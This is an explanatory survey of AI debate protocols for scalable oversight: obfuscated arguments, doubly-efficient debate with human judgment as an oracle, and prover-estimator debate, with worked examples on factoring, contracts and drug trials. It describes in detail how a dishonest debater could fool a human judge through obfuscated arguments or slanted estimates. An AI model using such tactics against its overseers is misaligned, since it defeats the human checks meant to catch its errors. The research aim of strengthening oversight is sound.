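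The more obvious warning signs of an obfuscated argument also appear in honest ones. Nobody would really have reached the conclusion through an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater who found the answer by intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge. Many honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are long and depend on every step. People have also believed some proofs for years before somebody found the mistake.

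One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful. Alice has to spread the chance of error over many claims without contradicting herself. This happens to be easy with prime factors, but it may often be hard, and people may be able to recognize the hard cases. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about the primality test itself, to see whether something prevents this.

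The post proposes its own test for the factoring debate. Bob multiplies two primes of his choice and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because he knows the factors, he can prove it if she answers falsely. The test works only if Bob can make questions whose answers he knows, and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

For some problems, Bob can't plant an answer. The post gives the example of a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that even finding one puzzle together with its solution is hard. Another reader objected that Alice could say she doesn't know the answer to Bob's question. That would count against her only if the question were about as hard as the ones in her argument, and the reply conceded that nobody yet knew a useful way to express this similarity.

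### Writing the argument out and checking at random

Another suggestion was to have both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands before the debate begins. Bob could then quote any passage that is unsupported or contradicts another. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down, so it can't handle problems beyond MA.

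Such arguments can be impractical even when their length is polynomial. If a model needs a million steps to reach a conclusion in its own terms, and the version people can follow takes the square of that number, the written argument would have a trillion steps.

Random checking can work if the argument is small, or if it is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, the judge will accept a claim if a majority of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail that test, so checking ten of them at random will find a bad one more than 95% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and ten checks may have only a 20% chance of finding it.

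The argument with 1,024 claims is even more fragile because every claim must be true. Li and colleagues prove that if the only way to learn what a person would judge is to ask, choosing the checks cleverly can't reduce the number of questions much. By their bound, being right at least 90% of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed, takes more than 800 questions, including any that Bob asks on the judge's behalf.

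Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and they believe many important decisions don't have arguments this small or this robust.

### Knowledge that comes from patterns

The problem is worse for things a model has learned without reasoning them out. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning in steps and by generalizing from data. Debate is designed to check knowledge that comes from reasoning in steps.

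Suppose one debater says that a physics problem is easier to solve using energy, the other says forces, and each claims that their approach has worked better on past problems. The debater who favors energy could try to break this claim into smaller ones by stating how well the approach did on each half of the training examples. The opponent would challenge one half, and they would keep splitting until they reached a single example. But as Barnes told Filan, an efficient model won't have kept a record of how each approach did on each example. Without that record, the honest debater can't tell which half the opponent is lying about, so this debate is also open to obfuscation.

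Barnes and Christiano were looking at another method for this kind of knowledge, imitative generalization, which Barnes illustrated with photographs of dogs. In the training photographs, every husky is standing in snow, so a neural network might learn to call any snowy picture a husky. The alternative is to search for a written guide to dog breeds that people can use to label the photographs. The best guide gives the right labels for the training photographs and seems plausible to people in advance. People would find a guide that describes huskies as large, fluffy dogs more plausible than one that calls any picture with snow in it a husky. They could then use the best guide to label new photographs.

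A guide to everything an advanced model knows would be far too long for a person to read, so people might need debate or amplification to examine it. Barnes didn't think any version they had in mind would work yet.

### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no debater trying to win, but the person or the model may still split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. According to a reply under *Debate update*, such a split is the counterpart of an obfuscated argument. A tree of subquestions that reaches the wrong answer this way can look just like a good one, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

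Suppose Hugh wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks the model about one range of possible factors at a time. The model can't factor the number, but it can answer "no factor here" for every range and be right about almost all of them. Hugh combines the answers correctly and concludes that the number is prime. The next version of the model then trains on his conclusion. Shah suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that existing methods for making models robust might deal with this, but said he felt very confused about how the two would interact.

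## Doubly-efficient debate with human judgment as an oracle

Debaters can avoid flaws that nobody can find by using only arguments short enough to write out and check in full. Barnes and Christiano saw this restriction as a disappointing limit on debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, accepted the limit and asked how much human judgment such a debate needs. In the simplest case, a person has to answer only one question, however long the argument is. The debate is called "doubly-efficient" because the honest debater and the judge must both work quickly.

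### Predicting people and asking them

The judge in the 2018 theorem is an algorithm whose rules everyone knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat human judgment as an oracle, O, which answers each question with "yes" or "no" in one step. Nobody has to know how the person reached the answer. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

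The debate is about a set of instructions, M, written in ordinary language. Some steps are routine, and others ask the oracle a question. The correct answer to a problem x, written Mᴼ(x), is whatever M would output if someone carried out every step and the oracle actually answered every question.

Both the debaters and the judge can use the oracle. A debater uses it by predicting what a person would say, and may lie about the prediction. When the judge uses it, an actual person answers, so only the judge's questions require human time.

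A (P, V, q)-debate protocol gives an honest strategy for each debater that runs in time P, and a judge who runs in time V and asks at most q questions. Alice argues that the answer is "yes", and Bob argues that it is "no". The protocol also has two probabilities, c above one-half and s below it:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible Bob.
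- Soundness: if the correct answer is "no", every possible Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob.

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, while the honest one has only time P. This makes the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie provable for a particular protocol. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater also had unlimited power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a protocol could then require an honest language model to search through every possible solution, which no real model can do.

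The definition also avoids the equilibrium problem that arose for cross-examination. The honest strategy has to work against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which debater chooses a strategy first.

### A contract with 1,000 clauses

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their model with legal contracts, where every passage has to be right and a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract with 1,000 clauses. The instructions M are to ask a lawyer whether each clause does what the client wants, ask whether each pair of clauses conflicts, and approve the contract if no answer reveals a problem. There are 1,000 questions about single clauses and 499,500 about pairs. At two minutes per question, a full-time lawyer would need more than eight years to answer them all.

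The debate takes the lawyer two minutes:

1. Alice, who says that the contract passes, writes out a full transcript of M. It includes her prediction of the lawyer's answer to each of the 500,500 questions.
2. Bob works through M himself and points to a step that Alice got wrong. For example, she wrote that clauses 112 and 840 are compatible, but one lets the client cancel at any time and the other forbids cancellation in the first year.
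3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it depends on. Here, a real lawyer reads the two clauses and says whether they conflict. If Bob had disputed a routine step, the judge would have carried it out.
4. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the contract deserves approval, an honest Alice writes a transcript with no wrong steps, so Bob has no error to point out. If it doesn't, a transcript that ends in approval must contain a wrong step, because correct steps would have led to rejection. Bob can find that step by carrying out M and comparing his results with the transcript. The honest debater always wins, so c is 1 and s is 0.

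This protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Bob can predict the answer to every question in M. In the factoring example, he knew that one of Alice's claims was false but couldn't tell which.

### The bounds

Alice's transcript is far too long for the judge to read in full, so the protocol lets the judge read selected parts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as a form of cross-examination. If the judge must read everything the debaters write, the debaters can use the halving debate from the 2018 theorem instead. If the last remaining step is a question for a person, the judge asks it.

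Theorem 5.1 shows that if M solves a problem in T steps using S bits of memory, the halving debate is an (O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1))-debate protocol in which the honest debater always wins. The judge checks about log T states of the computation, each of size S. The O(1) means the number of questions put to people doesn't grow with T.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions put to people |
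|---|---|---|---|
| Halving debate (Theorem 5.1) | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, read selectively (Theorem 5.3) | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, with answers that vary (Theorem 6.2) | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

Here l is the length of a question to the oracle, and K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers. In the first two rows, the honest debater does little more work than it takes to carry out M once.

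Alice can also propose the solution herself. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn but doesn't say how to find out. Alice writes a research plan and a justification for it, and M then consists of checking the justification and carrying out the plan. Almost the same bounds hold, so debate covers the problems in NP and MA when the person checking a solution is part of the computation. The time limit on the honest debater doesn't include the work of finding the solution.

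### When people's answers vary

Lawyers sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study an oracle that puts each question to a randomly chosen person. The correct answer is then "yes" if M would output "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, and "no" if it would output "yes" less than one-third of the time.

Randomness caused trouble for the 2018 protocol because Alice could choose the outcome of each random event, as with the thousand heads in a row. The new protocol takes this choice away from her:

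1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the transcript is 1.
2. A separate copy of each debater names a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if her probability is close enough to the fraction who answer "yes".
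5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the transcript decides it.

Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as one of them chooses honestly. Alice must give each toss of a fair coin a probability of about one-half, and she can no longer decide how it lands. In the caffeine example, she might exclude a study and claim that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this claim, the judge asks raters about that study and compares the result with 75%.

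Alice can still shift every probability by too little for the judge to detect, and thousands of these shifts may add up. The theorem limits their combined effect by requiring M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if the probability of each answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by less than K times that amount.

Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", and then each acquires a 0.1% chance of answering "yes". If M picks one person at random and outputs their answer, its chance of outputting "yes" also rises by 0.1 percentage points, so K is about 1. But if M outputs "yes" whenever the number of "yes" answers is odd, that chance rises from zero to 43%, so K is over 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the question of whether the number is odd as almost meaningless, since one person's mistake can flip the result.

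Under Theorem 6.2, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when she is right and at most 2/5 when she is wrong. Repeating the debate widens the gap, so the honest debater wins a best of 101 about 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, mainly to learn Lean.

The number of questions is constant in that it doesn't grow with T, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, settling one challenge takes about 20 million human answers. The debate therefore saves human effort over carrying out M only if M takes more than about 20 million steps, though a tighter proof might lower this threshold. For long computations, the bound offers a saving only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

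The contract example fails this test. If each of the 500,500 answers has a 1 in 500,500 chance of raising a false alarm, M will reject a perfect contract 63% of the time. K is then over 300,000, and K² is far larger than the number of questions in M. The instructions could instead require asking many lawyers each question and using the majority answer, so that a few stray objections wouldn't matter. This works unless the lawyers are almost evenly split on some clause.

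The judge's tolerance also allows the slanted estimates that Holland and colleagues studied. They propose checking Alice's estimates over several consecutive rounds, because a slant too small to prove in one round may become detectable if it persists.

### Why the judge needs Bob

Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that coin flips can replace Bob. But the proof works only if someone can write the judge's rules as a formula.

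Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions also have values when x is some other number, such as 17, and the judge catches Alice's lies by evaluating the expressions at random numbers like that. The method fails when the computation includes questions to a lawyer. A computer stores each question as a string of 0s and 1s, but the judge would need the lawyer's answer to a string with a 17 in it, which doesn't exist.

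No proof can fix this for every oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results from 1994 showing that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an oracle. The same is true of the PCP theorem, by which any proof in NP can be rewritten so that a judge who reads three random bits has a real chance of noticing an error.

Suppose only one pair of clauses in the contract conflicts and Alice says that none do. A judge who asks a lawyer 100 randomly chosen questions has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of asking about that pair. Rewriting Alice's list so that any error spreads through it doesn't help, because she can rewrite a false list as easily as a true one. Only the lawyer's answer about that pair can distinguish the two.

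The proofs carry over almost unchanged when Bob's judgment is the oracle. Optimal play in a two-statement debate still computes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) when H includes questions to a person. A result relativizes if it remains true when everyone gets access to the same oracle. The 2018 theorem relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE. Similarly, for NEXP, MIP = NEXP fails relative to some oracles, while cross-examination between competing debaters still works.

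*How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for judges whose reasoning nobody can write down, and it doesn't apply if the judge is a known program. Relativizing also isn't enough to make a method useful, because an oracle shared by everyone represents human intuition but not what only AI systems can see.

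*How to Avoid Debate* examines what a single prover can do under this requirement. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle, for much the same reason as in the contract example. But a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

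Suppose the output can change only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. Alice sends a cryptographic fingerprint of her full list of answers, so she can't alter the list later. She also proves that the list leads to her conclusion. The judge then checks 300 randomly chosen answers with real people. If more than 1% are wrong, the judge will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. This version is secure only against a prover with limited computing power, but the paper also has slower versions that work against any prover. The paper also covers one case that doesn't need this robustness to wrong answers, where the oracle is a simple enough polynomial.

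People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers being right wouldn't mean much. This is a reasonable argument for assuming robustness when the task is to survey the literature. The assumption fails when a client wants to know whether a contract contains even one bad clause, because a single answer can change the conclusion.

The judge could also do Bob's job. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes a general conversion in which the judge carries out the honest opponent's strategy, so the opponent's oracle queries are added to the judge's own. For the contract, the judge would have to ask real lawyers up to 500,500 more questions, which are unnecessary when Bob predicts the answers.

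### What the correct answer means

The contract debate gives the same verdict as the eight-year review. Brown-Cohen and Irving's aim in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is for training with debate to create the same incentives as unlimited human judgment would. The game value in the 2018 theorem matched the output of a known program, but here it matches the result of long and careful human judgment, which is much closer to the idealized verdict.

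The theorem defines correctness by the oracle's answers, so it cannot count a human answer as mistaken. Suppose the lawyer misremembers the law on cancellation and sees no conflict between clauses 112 and 840. Then "no conflict" is correct under the theorem's definition, and Bob loses if he challenges it. The game value is therefore the idealized verdict only if people apply their own standards correctly to each small question, and it is true only if those standards are also right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions, including those that people systematically get wrong.

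The verdict also depends on the instructions. If M includes no query about whether the contract is legal in the client's country, an illegal contract may win approval even under perfect play. Alice can propose better instructions and justify them, but then people have to judge the justification.

When the answers come from many people, the verdict may not be one that most of them would accept. Suppose a third of the lawyers object only to clause 5, another third object only to clause 9, and the rest have no objections. A majority approves each clause, so if the instructions follow the majority on each one, the verdict will be to approve the contract, even though two-thirds of the lawyers would reject it. The debate gives the correct output of the instructions, but it is hard to say whose idealized verdict that output is.

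### The price of writing everything out

The honest debater has to predict people's answers extremely well. If Alice is right about 99.99% of the 500,500 answers, her transcript contains about 50 mistakes, and Bob needs only one to defeat a contract that deserves approval. Even if she errs only once in a million answers, her chance of a transcript with no mistakes is 61%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are too accurate, and they ask whether it could work with debaters who predict people only approximately.

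If Bob is a copy of Alice, he may make the same wrong predictions and never challenge them. Training can correct such mistakes only when a debater happens to dispute the question and a person answers it. In this proposal, the debate continues after training without people. The system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, so the result is what the models predict people would conclude.

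The biggest drawback is the length of the transcript, which must spell out every step in a form that a person could judge, including steps the AI system itself would skip. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into such steps. It replies that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and that according to a widely held thesis in computer science, each can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still make the transcript impractically long, for example by turning a million steps into a trillion.

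Alice could shorten the work by writing out her own reasoning and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. If her reasoning has 10,000 steps, and each takes 10,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, the full transcript would have 100 million steps, but this debate needs only 20,000. However, Bob can no longer check everything, so obfuscated arguments become a problem again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the human oracle but changes the rules of the recursive debate to address this.

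## Prover-estimator debate

In the recursive debates of 2018, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw in Alice's argument. Doubly-efficient debate ensures that he can find it by having Alice write everything out. Prover-estimator debate returns to the short recursive format but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Alice can't identify a wrong probability.

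Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in 2025. The July 23, 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects an error in the main theorem. The theorem covers questions whose right answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a fast program could check with the help of human answers. As far as anyone knows, this class of questions is smaller than PSPACE, but the theorem doesn't require debaters to have unlimited computing power.

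### A round and its payoffs

Alice begins by answering "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small opening payment, multiplied by the probability that Bob gave to her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0).
2. She splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
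3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. He can also say how the subclaims depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the current claim, which may differ from the one he gave before. Alice receives a payoff for the difference.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

The payoff in step 4 is

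weight × (+1, −1 or 0) × (implied probability − earlier probability).

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and their answer (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied probability. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this claim, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the dispute. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the weight grows by a fixed factor each round.

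### An honest argument and an obfuscated one

Suppose a debate has one split, an opening payment of 0.1, and weights of 1 on the first round and 10 on the last.

In the honest case, Alice correctly claims that a drug works. She makes eight subclaims, each saying that a different trial was sound. The drug works if at least five of the trials were sound, and all eight were. The table shows what Alice can expect to earn for each of three ways Bob might play.

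| Bob's first estimate | Bob's estimates for the trials | Opening payment | First round | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% each | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 100% each | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 70% each | 0.04 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.04 |

In the second row, Bob starts with a lie and then tells the truth. Alice said that 40% was too low, so she collects the difference between 40% and 100%. In the third row, Bob sticks to his lie. To imply that the drug has only a 40% chance of working, he has to claim a 60% chance that at least four trials are unsound. The best he can do is to spread the doubt evenly across the trials, giving each a 70% chance of being sound. Alice picks any trial and says "too low", the judge finds that it was sound, and she earns 10 × 0.3. Bob does best by telling the truth from the start.

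The growing weights prevent Bob from escaping by telling a bigger lie later. Suppose both rounds had a weight of 1. Bob could open at 40% and then say that exactly four trials are unsound, without knowing which, so each has a 50% chance. His estimates would then imply that the drug doesn't work. Alice, who said "too low", would lose 0.4 and win back only 0.5 from the judge's answer about one trial. With a weight of 10 in the last round, she would win back 5.

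The obfuscated case is a small version of the RSA-2048 debate. Alice says that a number is prime, though both debaters know that it isn't. Its smallest factor lies in one of ten ranges, but searching a range takes an hour, which neither debater has. Alice makes ten subclaims, each saying that one of the ranges contains no factor. Under the 2018 form of debate, Bob would have to guess which range to dispute, and Alice would win nine times out of ten.

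Here Bob opens at 0%, so Alice gets no opening payment. He gives each subclaim a 90% chance and adds that exactly one is false. This implies 0% for the whole claim, as before, so Alice earns nothing in the first round. She then has to pick a range. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 1 when the range has no factor and loses 9 when it has one. The first outcome is nine times as likely, so her expected gain is zero. Saying "too high" also gives her zero on average. If she had admitted the number was composite, she would have earned the opening payment of 0.1.

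Bob still doesn't know where the factor is, but now he only has to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, while Alice has to find an error in his probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to code review, where a reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a long, tangled function but can see where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

This defense works only if Alice knows no more than Bob. Suppose she has secretly searched the seventh range and found the factor. She can say that 90% is too high for that range and earn 9. A reader raised this case in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power. The guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger model. In practice, the debaters could be copies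 of one model, with Bob also able to see Alice's context or internal reasoning.

### Stability

Alice could expose Bob's lie about the drug because he couldn't spread it thinly enough. To be wrong by 60 points about the drug, he had to be wrong by at least 30 points about some trial. Stability is the general form of this condition. Write 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and call the difference between Bob's probability and this number his error. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for any probabilities Bob might give,

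error in the implied probability of the claim ≤ ρ × largest error about any subclaim.

In words, small mistakes about the parts can't add up to a large mistake about the whole. When all the subclaims are true, ρ is the total number of subclaims divided by the number that would have to be false to overturn the conclusion. For the eight trials, four would have to be unsound, so ρ is 2. If two unsound trials were enough, ρ would be 4. If a single false subclaim is enough, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

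The effect builds up over several rounds. Suppose each claim has 100 subclaims and the debate splits claims three times, so the tree ends in a million small claims. Bob is completely wrong about the first claim but never contradicts himself, and Alice always follows his largest error.

| Bob's largest error | ρ = 4 | ρ = 100 (every subclaim must be true) |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | 100 points | 100 points |
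| After one split | at least 25 points | at least 1 point |
| After two splits | at least 6.25 points | at least 0.01 points |
| After three splits | at least 1.6 points | at least 0.0001 points |

With ρ = 4, Alice ends at a claim where Bob's error is large enough to matter, and the last round's weight can make up for the shrinking. With ρ = 100, Bob can be so close to right about every small claim that Alice can gain very little from his error.

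### The error in the 2025 theorem

The 2025 preprint also required stability, but its definition mistakenly limited changes in the conditional probabilities of the subclaims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found the error and fixed it by limiting changes in the marginal probabilities instead.

A marginal probability is the chance that a subclaim is true when we know nothing about the others. A conditional probability is the chance that it is true given what we know about the others. In the factoring debate, each range has a 90% marginal probability of containing no factor. But if we learn that the first nine ranges contain no factor, the conditional probability that the tenth contains none is 0%, because the factor must be in one of the ten.

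The difference changes how stable an argument looks. Suppose Bob's probability for each sound trial may be wrong by 10 points. If this limit applies to conditional probabilities, each trial has at most a 10% chance of being unsound, whatever happened in the others. The chance that four or more are unsound is then at most about 0.5%, so the argument looks very stable. If the limit applies only to marginal probabilities, Bob can link the trials by claiming a 10% chance that the first four are all unsound and a separate 10% chance that the last four are. Each trial still has only a 10% chance of being unsound, but the conclusion now fails 20% of the time.

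Bob needs to be free to link subclaims to defend against obfuscation. If he had treated the ten ranges as independent, his estimates would have implied a 35% chance that the composite number was prime, and Alice could have exploited the contradiction. But a dishonest Bob can use the same freedom against an honest argument, so the argument has to be stable against linked errors too.

Both guarantees still hold in the 2026 version, but for any given ρ the condition on honest arguments is now stricter. The preprint's main theorem used ρ = ½, so errors would halve at each step from the subclaims up to the claim. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be less than 1 if the subclaims matter at all, because Bob can always say there is a small chance that just enough of them fail together, and his error about the claim is then as large as his error about any of them.

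The preprint used this halving to estimate that roughly *n* debates would be enough for a useful training signal when an argument has *n*ᶜ steps, where *c* is a fixed power. For *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 3, that would be about a thousand debates for an argument of a billion steps. This estimate can't carry over unchanged, because errors can now grow at each level.

### Completeness and soundness

Let *w* be the opening payment, and let ε and η be small tolerances. The guarantees then take this form:

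- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and can split the question in a stable way, she has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least (1 − ε)*w* against every possible Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of comparable cost who keeps her average payoff to at most *w* times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus η.

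Together, these make honesty the better strategy. Suppose ε is 1%, η is 1% of *w*, and every question has a stable argument. An honest Alice earns at least 0.99*w*. If Alice answers 5% of questions wrongly, a good Bob can limit her to 0.95*w* + 0.01*w* = 0.96*w*. At equilibrium, she can be wrong on at most 2% of questions, because otherwise she would earn more by being honest.

Only completeness requires stability. Soundness still holds if Alice uses an unstable argument, or one whose subclaims nobody can answer. The 2026 version describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

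Developers can also use the average payoff to check the training. If it stays near *w* against a strong Bob, Alice must be answering most questions correctly. A high payoff against a weak Bob doesn't show this, because Alice may be benefiting from his mistakes.

### Why the prover commits first

The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and replies. Alice is the leader here, so she chooses the strategy that does best for her given how Bob will reply.

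The two guarantees require this order. An honest Alice can go first because her strategy works against every Bob. Bob's strategy depends on hers because he has to give probabilities in which she can't find errors using her particular search method. No single set of estimates that Bob can feasibly compute needs to work against every Alice.

Fixing the order also settles the problem from the four-point coloring debate, where the outcome depended on who chose first. In training, Bob should therefore adapt to the current Alice before she changes again. Otherwise, Alice may learn to exploit estimates that a better Bob would have corrected.

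### How Bob can afford to keep up

Bob can't simply report the truth, since in an obfuscated argument he doesn't know it. The proof shows that he can give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. It constructs them for a fixed Alice as follows:

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the correct answers, averaged over all the questions. The test may consult Alice's strategy but can do little other work.
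3. If there is such a test, shift Bob's probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference it detects, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no test can detect a difference larger than some small δ.

Alice's decisions about where to dispute and in which direction are tests of this kind, so once step 2 finds nothing, she can expect to gain almost nothing from any dispute.

The procedure is a form of gradient descent, a standard method of improving a model by many small corrections. Known results limit the number of corrections it needs, which in the 2025 preprint is at most proportional to 2^*q*/δ², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. Bob can compute the final probabilities with a circuit that queries Alice's strategy, and the circuit's size for one round grows in proportion to 2^(2*q*)/δ². With ten subclaims and δ = 0.01, this is about 10 billion before multiplying by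 the remaining factors, so the bound is reasonable only if each split has few subclaims. The circuit also grows with the depth of the debate, because δ has to be well below the opening payment, which shrinks as debates get deeper. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists removing one of the factors in the bound, or showing that it is necessary, as an open problem.

Nobody can run the procedure, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the correct answers, which we don't have when we need a debate. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but ordinary training has to find one without the correct answers.

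### What "on average" allows

The soundness guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge can tell who is right in any particular debate. In the factoring example, Alice gains nine times out of ten by saying that 90% is too low, and loses those gains only in the tenth debate. Someone who read one transcript would probably see Alice win an argument for a false claim.

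The average also doesn't show which questions Alice gets wrong. If she answers a million questions and the guarantee allows a 2% error rate, all 20,000 wrong answers could concern one rare but important subject. Questions are weighted by how often they come up in training, so a question that almost never comes up barely affects the average.

For the same reason, the value of a single game can no longer serve as the answer to a single question. In the 2018 theorem, optimal play on a question gives the right verdict on that question. Here, the answer is whatever Alice gives when she plays her best strategy, and that strategy is guaranteed to be right about most questions from a given source. This is a considerably weaker definition of what a judge would conclude about a particular question.

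### True claims without a stable argument

Suppose the contract in the earlier example has 1,000 clauses, all fine, and one bad clause would be enough to reject it. Alice correctly says that the contract passes. Bob dishonestly starts by estimating a 0% chance that it passes, claiming that exactly one clause is bad but not knowing which. He then gives each clause a 99.9% chance of being fine, so his estimates are consistent. Alice can challenge his estimate for any clause as too low, but with a weight of 10, she earns only 0.01 when the lawyer confirms that the clause is fine.

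Completeness would have guaranteed her nearly 0.1. If the contract contained a bad clause that neither debater could find, a dishonest Alice could earn the same 0.01 whenever Bob's estimate was a tenth of a point too low. A payoff this small doesn't distinguish a sound contract from a flawed one, so to be cautious, the protocol rejects Alice's argument in both cases.

A lawyer who spent eight years checking the whole contract would approve it, so the idealized verdict is approval. The equilibrium outcome can still be to withhold approval, even if the lawyer makes no mistakes and Alice knows that every clause is fine. If her argument fails, we can infer only that she had no stable case she could defend, not that full reflection would reach the opposite conclusion.

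However, Alice needs only one stable argument, and may be able to reach the same conclusion another way. As with the robustness requirement for single provers, the loss is also easier to accept when the subclaims are rough human judgments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares stability to the sensitivity checks in medical reviews, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. But a correct mathematical proof can depend on every step, so requiring stability excludes good arguments in mathematics.

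The 2025 preprint offered one way to find stable arguments. If each human judgment has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can replace the judgment with a majority vote over those pieces. John von Neumann used a similar method in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. As with the hotel reviews, someone still has to know that the pieces are independent, and asking more people about each one can't establish this. The proof also used the old definition of stability. Under the new one, independence alone helps less, because a dishonest Bob can still say that the pieces will all fail together.

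### Whether this solves obfuscation

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called the technical work impressive but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for debate. She also considered the paper's title somewhat misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at UK AISI, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He suggested that Barnes might already have thought obfuscation threatened only completeness, or that she might think the Bob in the proof needed too much computation to be practical.

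Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough for soundness. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol did this for the examples in *Debate update*. Brown-Cohen and Irving similarly concede in their post that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

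The disagreement is mostly about what would count as a solution. Prover-estimator debate can accept a long argument without anyone writing it all out, provided the argument is stable, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments. This improves on the 2020 rules, under which Alice could win with an obfuscated argument. But the protocol still rejects long, fragile arguments, including the honest ones that Barnes and Christiano worried about.

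Barnes described a protocol that would go further by distinguishing cases where the debaters could easily tell which part of an argument contains a flaw from cases where they couldn't. It could accept the proof behind the fast primality test, where experts can quickly judge each lemma, and reject Alice's factoring argument, even though both arguments are unstable.

She also saw some hope that the problem is rare. It may be hard to construct obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims, and the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. However, she thought counterexamples were easy to find. Christiano had suggested one, a model that learns to translate a language without any translated examples. It may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument that would convince someone else of its meaning.

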